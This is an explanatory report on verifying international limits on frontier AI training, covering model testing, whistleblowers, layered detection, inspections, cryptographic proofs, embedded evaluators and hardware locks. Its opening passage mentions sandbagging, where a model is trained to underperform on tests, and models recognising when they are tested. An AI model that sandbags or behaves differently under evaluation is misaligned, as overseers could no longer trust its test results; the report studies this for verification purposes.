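Inspectors could also test what a party's models can do. A high score shows that a model has the ability being tested, but a low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the developer may have trained the model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Pachocki expected future models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make low scores even less informative.

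The inspectors must also know they are testing the right model. Cedar could hand over a weak model for testing and keep using a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the tests in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Software there could confirm that the weights under test match those the developer trained or released. Baker and colleagues report that the British government's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect such a test against a capable state.

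In March 2026 MIRI's *Summary* restated Scher and Thiergart's findings for a general audience and updated some of them. AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, though a slowdown might let evaluators catch up. Manufacturers had also begun selling more chips specialised for running finished models. MIRI thought these chips would probably be inefficient for training, but that a determined state might train models on them anyway, so inspectors should not exempt a chip because of how its maker advertises it.

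Tests can still provide clues that chip counts do not. If Cedar releases a model that is much better than its declared compute would suggest, Birch has a reason to ask for an explanation, though a better algorithm could account for the difference.

### People who know

People working on a secret training run could also expose it. Baker and colleagues found that developers named 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a team of ten. A cheater would therefore keep the team small and choose people who are loyal or afraid, and each of them could have a much lower than 1 per cent chance of reporting.

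An agreement can make it more likely that staff expose violations. Employees can only report a false declaration if they know what their employer declared, so Baker and colleagues proposed letting them see parts of the declaration in confidence. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Anonymous reporting channels and rewards could also help. Inspectors could interview other employees and look for contradictions in their accounts. They would keep to agreed questions so that staff don't give away trade secrets.

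Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But such evidence is awkward to use. If Washington learns from a spy that Cedar is cheating, it may not want to explain how it knows, and other members may not believe an accusation without proof.

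These methods need little new technology, so they could start sooner than most of the others. They would also make the technical checks harder to defeat, because someone would have to tamper with the meters or alter the chip design, and that person could reveal it. But they will become less effective if AI takes over more of the work and developers need fewer people.

### How ready is all this?

The three studies agree that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI, but they share contributors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Miles Brundage worked on the studies by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues. Aaron Scher also worked on the Harack study and wrote the 2024 study with Lisa Thiergart. The conclusions also rest largely on published research and expert opinion about designs that engineers had mostly not yet built. Baker and colleagues interviewed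 18 experts and could think of a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified. That is encouraging, but it does not replace having skilled attackers try to defeat a working system.

The studies seem to contradict one another on timing. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and they thought a few years might be enough. One of their schemes requires special verification hardware in data centres and a computing centre that both sides have checked and trust. Scher and Thiergart considered many agreements verifiable even if states needed them very soon, although they too expected most individual methods to take years of research.

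Scher and Thiergart differ from Harack and colleagues mainly in how much intrusion they thought governments would accept. Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political will and argued that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues looked for methods that would work even if the data centres handled military secrets. Either view could turn out to be right, because a frightened government might allow inspections that it would refuse in calmer times.

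Researchers also disagree about how much whistleblowers, interviews and spying can reveal. Scher and Thiergart expected whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues called their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues listed six layers of verification, each of which they thought could in principle check every part of an agreement: intelligence work, whistleblowers, interviews, logs kept by chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Harack and colleagues thought that spying and satellites could show the broad outline of another state's AI programme but were of limited use for finding out what its chips computed.

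Scope explains some of the remaining differences. Baker and colleagues considered thousands of chips working for months and suggested that inspectors might reasonably ignore anything below hundreds of thousands. Harack and colleagues wanted to cover small data centres as well. Scher and Thiergart feared that a cheater could combine sites of about 5,000 chips into one large run.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, in less than two years. In March 2026 MIRI still listed secure chips and trusted hardware among the good targets for research. The estimate of a "few years of serious effort" starts when someone funds the work, so the completion date gets later until someone does.

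For Alder, Birch and Cedar, the existing methods may be enough to start with. Inspectors could count chips, satellites could look for large new sites, and employees could report what they know. An undeclared run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be hard to hide from all three, but they would give little assurance that the parties were keeping to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Adding the layers together

Several imperfect checks can together catch most violations if they succeed or fail independently. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together miss 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, and catch 87.5 per cent. But one precaution may defeat several checks at once. For example, keeping the team small and closely watched leaves little for either whistleblower programmes or interviews to find. If 30 per cent of violations are undetectable by any of the three checks, and each check still catches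 half of all violations and is otherwise independent, together they catch only 68 per cent. If all three miss the same violations, they catch only half, the same as one check alone.

A cheater will also look for the easiest route, so a system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If the parties would catch 87.5 per cent of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 20 per cent of those at hidden sites, Cedar will build a hidden site, and another power meter at a declared data centre would not help catch its forbidden runs.

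Under the payoffs used earlier, Alder gets 5 a month while it cheats undetected, 3 while both comply and 1 after discovery. A 5.3 per cent chance of discovery each month is then enough to make compliance the better choice. At that rate, a 90-day run would finish undetected about 85 per cent of the time. Alder would still comply, because the others would probably find out later and the punishment would last.

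That reasoning fails if the finished run could give Alder a decisive lead, because the run must then be discovered before it ends. A 90 per cent chance of catching a 90-day run in time requires a monthly chance of discovery of 54 per cent, ten times as high. So the parties' view of how much one run could achieve matters as much as the quality of the instruments. People who expect slow progress can reasonably be satisfied with checks that would be useless to someone who expects a sudden breakthrough.

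Each extra layer of checking adds false alarms. If three layers each wrongly report a violation in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is 77 per cent. Waiting until two layers agree cuts that chance to about 3 per cent, but the parties then catch only half of real violations.

### What is hardest to see

Better algorithms let a developer build the same model with less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP when the parties sign will take 2.5 × 10²⁶ when the cap expires two years later, and a cheater will be able to train it in 90 days with 80,000 chips instead of 320,000. Baker and colleagues concluded that states probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely with a fixed limit. They saw verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences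 before those capabilities spread.

The research behind such improvements is difficult to observe because it consists of ideas and small experiments, which don't need a large data centre. Larsen and colleagues worried that companies under a cap would keep finding better methods without using them. If the agreement collapsed or someone stole the methods, whoever had them could make up the lost ground very quickly. They wanted an agreement to limit this research too. Inspectors would then have to judge what scientists are working on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

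AI systems that do research make compliance even harder to check. A power meter may not distinguish a thousand AI agents improving a training algorithm from a thousand answering customers. The islands of 128 chips would not stop the research agents either, because that design deliberately allows models to read and write text. An inspector would have to see what the agents were working on or measure the results, for example by tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, as Kaplan proposed.

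The acceleration that Cotra and Denain identified in OpenAI's loss figures began around February 2026. Outsiders could try the company's new models in the following months, but they could not see the loss curve until OpenAI chose to publish it in late November. An embedded evaluator with access to internal records might have noticed the change within weeks.

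## Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

An evaluator who reads a developer's internal records to check its compliance could also learn how to copy its best model. A developer may therefore refuse inspection even if it has kept every promise, and its rivals can't easily tell its refusal from a cheater's.

### Too little access or too much

States have long had this problem with weapons. Limiting arms would save them a great deal of money, and a state could prove it had complied by letting the other side inspect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to this because inspectors able to find banned weapons would also learn things that help in an attack.

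In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the monitor is likely enough to detect cheating that the other state is better off complying. The security requirement is that the monitor doesn't learn so much that it would rather use the information to attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement.

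Suppose Cedar admits inspectors from Washington. Each month of secret work would cost Cedar k and have a chance λ of producing a breakthrough worth G. If it produced nothing that month, the inspectors would still detect the work with probability τ. S is what the two sides together save by not racing, which Washington can offer Cedar as a reward for complying and withdraw if Cedar cheats. Leaving out the small discount for a month's delay, Cedar complies if

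[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With λ at 5 per cent, G at 200, S at 40 and k at 2, the inspectors need a 16 per cent chance of detection each month. If secret work is twice as likely to succeed, they need 39 per cent. Suppose that Washington would learn so much from inspections with more than a 30 per cent chance of detection that it would prefer to exploit what it learned. An agreement is then possible in the first case, with a chance of detection between 16 and 30 per cent, but impossible in the second.

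In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, Washington would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Until then, both sides would save the resources that racing would use. The model leaves out false alarms, but this result is a strong reason to look for inspections that reveal fewer secrets.

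Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Spies and satellites could not replace the inspectors. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002 American analysts had little direct evidence of active programmes, but they presumed the programmes existed because Iraq was skilled at hiding them. The United States invaded the next year.

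After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would react if he refused inspectors. That complicates the story about a coup, but his government still feared what inspections would reveal.

The same fear affected which arms states were willing to limit. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

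### What an inspector could take away

Coe and Vaynman expected transparency and security to conflict most when the banned item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. They contrasted a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. A cap on very large training runs is more like the ban on producing material, while a ban on research into better algorithms would be more like the ban on making weapons.

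Even an inspector who only wants to check a large training run gets close to valuable secrets. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card. Training methods are even easier to take, because an inspector can remember them.

Inspection carries another danger if Cedar's data centre also serves the Chinese armed forces. A device that samples its network traffic may pick up classified data, and a map of its power and cooling systems would help someone planning an attack. Cedar might also have to show which chips it had obtained despite American export controls. Alder, which is ahead, has more to fear from copying. So the two may want different safeguards, and one may reject an inspection that the other considers harmless.

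### Answering one question and no others

Inspectors can sometimes watch a point that a violation would have to pass through but most secrets would not. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe an example from a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could likewise count the chips going in and out, but they would not learn what the chips inside were doing.

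The parties could install a measuring device that reports only whether the site is within the limit. Cedar would worry that the device secretly sent out more, and the inspectors would worry that Cedar had altered it to falsely report compliance. To address both worries, the two sides could agree on a simple design, build many copies, and let each side take some at random to pull apart. If one copy in ten had been altered, examining 30 would give a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one altered copy. Each side still has to trust its own engineers to recognise an alteration. Random sampling also fails if the factory built the same hidden flaw into every copy, since the examiners would have no clean copy to compare the others with.

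*Confidential computing* relies on a trusted execution environment, in which the chip encrypts the data it is processing and holds a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. When Cedar loads a program, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. The program might add up the FLOP in Cedar's training logs and print only whether the total is below 10²⁷. Inspectors compare the signed fingerprint with that of the program they approved. If they match, the inspectors know that this program produced the answer, though they never see the logs. If the logs are false, the answer will be false too.

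Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which usually installs the key. If Nvidia makes the chip, Cedar has to believe that Washington has no copy of the key, and Washington has to believe that Chinese engineers will not extract it, even if they take the chip to a laboratory.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the manufacturer. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by Anthropic researchers and outside cryptographers, describes FlashProve, which uses zkSNARKs, a kind of proof that can show a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. A company commits to one model and can then prove that this model produced a given answer. If inspectors could demand proofs for the answers customers received, Cedar could not show inspectors a weak model and secretly serve customers a stronger one. Anthropic suggested that proofs like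 these might help verify limits on the pace of AI.

A proof that a model produced an answer does not show how much compute was used to train the model, or whether Cedar has another model that it never committed to. Proving an answer also takes far more compute than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A company could not prove every answer with that overhead, but proving one in ten thousand would add less than 1 per cent to its computing bill. Inspectors would have to choose those answers at random after the company had given them.

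Unlike watching trucks at a gate, signed fingerprints and cryptographic proofs depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice. If an AI system or a mathematician found a shortcut, someone could forge signatures to make an unapproved program look approved, or find two models with the same fingerprint and swap one for the other. The parties could repair either weakness by changing the mathematics, if they had built the devices to allow it. Broken encryption would be worse, because a rival may have stored encrypted copies of the weights for years in the hope of reading them.

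A sealed joint facility relies on guards more than on mathematics. Cedar would bring its records to a building that both sides guard, and the inspectors would bring their software. Computers with no outside connection would run the check, and only an agreed answer would leave the building. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, so a thousand answers could reveal at most a thousand bits of an eight-trillion-bit model. Both sides have to trust that nobody hid a transmitter and that the host government will not seize the building. A neutral host would reduce the risk of seizure.

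The last approach is to let human inspectors look around and then screen their notes. People can notice a violation that no one designed a device to find. But Cedar has to trust the inspectors not to pass on what they remember, and the other parties have to trust Cedar not to delete evidence of cheating in the name of secrecy. An arbitrator could review disputed deletions if the parties can agree on one they would all allow to see the secrets.

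### Rivals, international staff or private auditors

Inspectors from rival parties have the strongest motive both to find violations and to steal secrets, and their accusations may not convince anyone else. Third parties find international staff easier to believe, though these inspectors may still be loyal to their home countries. Private auditors may know the technology best, but they may come to depend on the companies they audit.

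Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who has carried out inspections in the past, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms, while an institution, either created by the treaty or already existing, supplied inspectors under 4.9 per cent. In treaties among more states, institutions supplied inspectors under 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms.

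The number of parties helps to explain the difference. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all inspect one another, they need six inspection arrangements, because each must inspect two others. Ten parties would need 90. A single inspectorate can also afford permanent equipment, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of rival states. But two-state treaties had the advantage of containing all ten of the database's clauses against interfering with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and all seven of its bans on concealment. An AI agreement with more parties could adopt such clauses too.

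The researchers recommended a new international inspectorate for AI that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and visit suspicious sites. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse countries with powerful allies. The researchers saw strong historical precedent for institutional inspectors, although more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties had none. The database records only what states agreed to, so it can't show how well the mechanisms worked. If Coe and Vaynman are right, it also over-represents easy cases, because states did not sign treaties where inspection would have exposed too much.

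An AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. It would also have to keep rewriting its procedures. The procedures for chemical weapons inspections date from 1997 and mostly still work, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

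### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are a private version of this arrangement. Under the September plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), they verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

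Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it said that embedded evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions about releasing them and speak directly to employees. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work itself, though it said that money from a common pool or a government would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

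In October the company announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting this standard than Accenture does because it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

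Anthropic's terms for publication also changed. When METR staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did neither. Under the new arrangement, six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). That permission does not by itself let them publish the supporting evidence.

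Each group of evaluators is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's first large study under these arrangements measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. Lorica pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building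 AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

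Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used its right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. It also described the missing evidence in general terms. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are training secrets that a rival would want, so the redactions may have been honest, though a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

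An outsider can reasonably believe that informed people outside Anthropic saw a marked acceleration, but cannot check its size or cause. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also admitted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The main finding is weak evidence of METR's independence, because Amodei had already argued in September that AI was speeding up AI research.

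A companion review is better evidence of METR's independence. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a best estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

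Another incident is more worrying for an agreement. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company can do that when the evaluation is voluntary. If Alder could do the same under the cap, it could cancel any check that was going badly, and Birch would learn nothing from the ones Alder allowed to finish. The agreement would have to forbid parties from cancelling checks, or at least require the evaluators to report any cancellation to the other parties.

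Checking the cap might need fewer redactions than METR's study did, because a yes-or-no answer about the size of Alder's runs would hardly help Birch build better models. The evaluators would still need complete records of Alder's computing, and Anthropic lists compute among the things it cannot share publicly. Cedar may also not believe an American organisation that Alder chose. Cedar could send its own evaluator to examine the same records, but Alder would then have to worry about what information that person took home.

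Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a more basic objection to asking evaluators to verify safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. If evaluators also keep their evidence secret, other researchers cannot debate it and develop better standards. A FLOP cap largely avoids this problem because the parties can agree in advance on what counts as a breach.

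## Collateral, hardware locks and shared control

Even if evaluators proved that Alder had broken the cap, Birch and Cedar would still have to decide whether to punish it, and Alder might bet that they wouldn't. Alder can remove that doubt by arranging its own punishment when it signs the agreement. This is a *commitment device*, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible.

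### Hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy believes that it will fight. Giving up freedom can also make a promise believable. Companies have a legal right to be sued, and nobody would lend money to a company without it. For promises that no court can enforce, Schelling pointed to older devices such as exchanging hostages.

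Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade in 1983. A supplier may hesitate to build a factory that can serve only one customer, because the customer could cancel or demand a lower price once the factory is finished. The supplier can safely build if the customer puts up a hostage, something valuable that it loses if it cancels. Williamson added that the best hostage is precious to the giver but of little use to the holder, because a holder who could use it might keep it even if the giver honored the deal.

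*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research, considers how a hostage can compensate the injured party and signal the giver's intentions, as well as deter cheating. A large deposit can be a signal because a developer that plans to cheat will be more reluctant to put one up than a developer that doesn't.

### How much collateral is enough?

Suppose Alder deposits a sum C with a bank and forfeits it if inspectors prove a breach. If cheating would bring Alder a gain of G, and the chance of detection is q, the deposit deters Alder when

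q × C > G.

Suppose exceeding the cap would earn Alder $2 billion, and inspectors have the same 5.3 per cent chance of discovering it each month as before, or about 15 per cent over a 90-day run. If the bank returned the deposit when the run ended, the deposit would have to be more than $13 billion to deter Alder. If the bank kept the money for two years while inspectors continued looking, the chance of discovery would rise to 73 per cent, and a deposit of $2.8 billion would be enough.

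Mistakes make collateral more expensive. If an honest Alder had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly losing its deposit, cheating would add only 63 percentage points to that risk. The deposit would have to rise to about $3.2 billion, and Alder would lose $320 million on average even if it never cheated.

A cash deposit does not deter cheating when the prize is a decisive lead. Suppose the forbidden run has a 30 per cent chance of giving Alder a lead worth $5 trillion. The expected gain is $1.5 trillion, so even with a 73 per cent chance of detection the deposit would have to exceed $2 trillion, more than twice investors' valuation of Anthropic in mid-2026. A larger deposit would not solve the problem either. If Alder won before anyone found out, it might be able to force the bank to return the money, or might no longer need it, so the loss has to take effect while the run is still going on.

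### What a developer could pledge

A deposit needs a holder that none of the parties can pressure, and someone to rule on whether a breach occurred. States already keep reserves abroad that could serve as deposits. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Their ability to freeze the money had not prevented the invasion, though nobody had clearly told Moscow beforehand that the reserves were at stake.

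A cheater would find chips harder to do without. Cedar could place 200,000 of its chips in the United States, and Alder and Birch could place as many in China. These are poor hostages by Williamson's test, because the host could use them. A host with 200,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than five months. Exchanging equal numbers helps, since a host that seized the foreign chips would probably lose the ones it had placed abroad.

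The parties could also pool chips in a jointly held facility in a neutral country, and any party that cheated would lose its share. That loss would hurt most if the facility were the only place where members could do large runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers the further step of moving all frontier development into one international project, but calls this a significant political ask. Chips also lose value as collateral over time, so the parties would have to keep adding to what they had pledged. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

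Cross-ownership gives each company a stake in its rival. If Alder owned 30 per cent of Birch, cheating that cost Birch $8 billion would cost Alder $2.4 billion through its shares. If Birch also owned part of Alder, it would have less to fear from Alder winning. But such holdings invite antitrust objections, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome them between Alder and Cedar. They may also do little to restrain the companies. Google has owned part of Anthropic since 2023, and the two still compete at the frontier. A company with a decisive lead could also choose not to honour its rival's shares, which would then lose their value.

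Supplies that others can cut off act as collateral, even though no one deposits them. Besides TSMC and ASML, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. But a cut-off works slowly because the chips already installed keep running. If rivals' computing power grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate that Petrie and Aarne cite for installed Nvidia chips, a party that could buy no more would fall behind by about a fifth in three months and by more than half in a year. A secret 90-day run would therefore finish before the shortage had much effect.

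Cutting the electricity would shut down the chips at once. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort for monitored sites, since an operator can switch off all the chips in a building from a single point. But in Cedar's case, that operator would be in China and answer to the Chinese government.

### A lock inside the chip

A lock built into each chip could make the penalty fast and hard to refuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance unless its owner regularly loads a new signed permission. If Cedar had a million such chips, worth $30,000 each, it would in effect have pledged $30 billion of collateral while keeping the chips in its own buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four include some kind of off switch.

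*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would extend such a lock to many kinds of rule. The researcher David Dalrymple conceived the idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. According to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), the aim was to make it technically impossible for any party to break the agreed rules alone. The American think tank IFP argues that software alone would not be enough because there are many cheap ways to tamper with it.

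*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview in the series, starts with a *guarantee processor*, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. When Cedar trains a model, each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the results, and the next processor adds its own count. Cedar can then give the others a receipt showing only that training used less than 10²⁷ FLOP. Confidential computing relies on similar signatures.

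A sealed enclosure protects both chips. In one design, a fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and battery-powered sensors detect the electrical change if someone cuts the mesh. The enclosure then wipes the secret key so the processor can no longer sign receipts. It can also destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge. But the seal makes repairs difficult. Petrie and Aarne note that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Manufacturers could put spare chips inside each enclosure, but a cheater might still disguise tampering as maintenance.

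The parties write the rules as software and sign it with their keys, and the guarantee processor accepts only updates with the required signatures. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then stops working until its owner installs the next update. If the others caught Cedar and withheld the next update, its current three-month update could still last until a 90-day run was nearly finished. Monthly updates would leave Cedar less time but give honest operators more work.

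### Reporting or blocking

If Cedar tries to exceed the cap, the result depends on how the parties configured the device. In the blocking version, the guarantee processor halts the run. In the reporting version, Cedar can finish the run but cannot produce the receipt the others expect. They then have to decide how to respond, as they would after any other breach.

Blocking would make it harder for a new government to leave the agreement, because its chips would still enforce the old rules. The government would have to break the locks or manufacture chips without them, which would give the other parties time to react. This partly solves Jervis's problem of leaders who cannot bind their successors.

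Yet Aarne and Petrie thought an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. If Cedar secretly found a way round the blocking version, it could race while Alder and Birch were still locked. Under the reporting version, Alder and Birch could start racing too as soon as they found out.

Their model makes the difference explicit. Two blocs value a lasting agreement at 1, and value both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Winning is worth V, a race has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise the bloc that defects first wins with probability w. Neither bloc defects if

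V × (1 − p) × w < 1.

With V at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74 per cent. Suppose quick detection keeps w at 60 per cent in the reporting version, but a secret way round the locks would raise it to 80 per cent in the blocking version. The left side is then 0.81 for the reporting version and 1.08 for the blocking version, so only the reporting version holds.

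The result depends heavily on V. A bloc that thinks winning is ten times as good as the agreement will defect even without a head start, unless it puts the chance of catastrophe above 80 per cent. Blocking a breach would also be better than reporting it if a breach lasting a few hours could decide the race, because the report would arrive too late. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not think a breach that short could plausibly be decisive.

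### How soon could it work?

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expected that early versions might have to be less secure and support a narrower range of rules. They had already given up part of Dalrymple's original idea, in which chips would enforce every rule automatically and nobody would need to know where the chips were. A chip cannot distinguish an owner who is looking for software flaws to repair them from one who is looking for flaws to exploit.

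The 2024 memo forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning it was technically plausible but had no working prototype.

Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the locks to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Deployment might take two to four years if engineers could easily fit the locks to existing chips, for example by replacing their network cards. The two-year cap among Alder, Birch and Cedar would therefore probably expire before they could rely on these locks, but they could start the work now for a later agreement.

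### How many parties must agree?

The parties could also set the locks so that a large training run starts only after k of the n parties have signed, and they could require the same for changes to the rules. Any k parties can then act against the wishes of the rest, and any n − k + 1 can block a run or a rule change by refusing to sign.

Suppose ten parties vote on a harmless run, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of withholding consent because of a political quarrel, a lost key or a wish for concessions.

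| Consents needed (k) | Parties that the others can overrule | Parties needed to block | Chance that the harmless run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 98.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 59.9% |

A low k (the number of consents required) lets a few parties control the others, but raising it makes it easier for a few to stop everything. With only three parties, if two consents are enough, the American companies Alder and Birch can always overrule Cedar. Requiring all three lets any of them block the other two. Aarne and Petrie expected major states to insist on a veto, partly because a majority could otherwise write rules that slowed down one country's chips.

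Requiring every party's consent for a training run lets the most cautious party stop it, but requiring the same consent for a stricter rule lets the party least worried about danger keep the old rule in place. Rules built into hardware may already be hard enough to change, even without a veto.

If the chips stop working after an expiry date unless all parties sign the next update, one party can threaten to shut down everyone's AI. Aarne and Petrie suggested letting a smaller group extend the existing rules. But if one signature were enough, Cedar could agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its own chips. Requiring a majority makes that harder, though in a group of three, two parties could still extort concessions from the third.

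Ansari rated shared control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. Nobody had built a prototype, settled who would manage the keys, or decided what should happen when a party does not answer.

### Who guards the device?

A designer could leave a hidden weakness in the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs design the device together, or that each supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip working only when both processors agree. A secret weakness in one processor would then not be enough to break the rules. But either bloc could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

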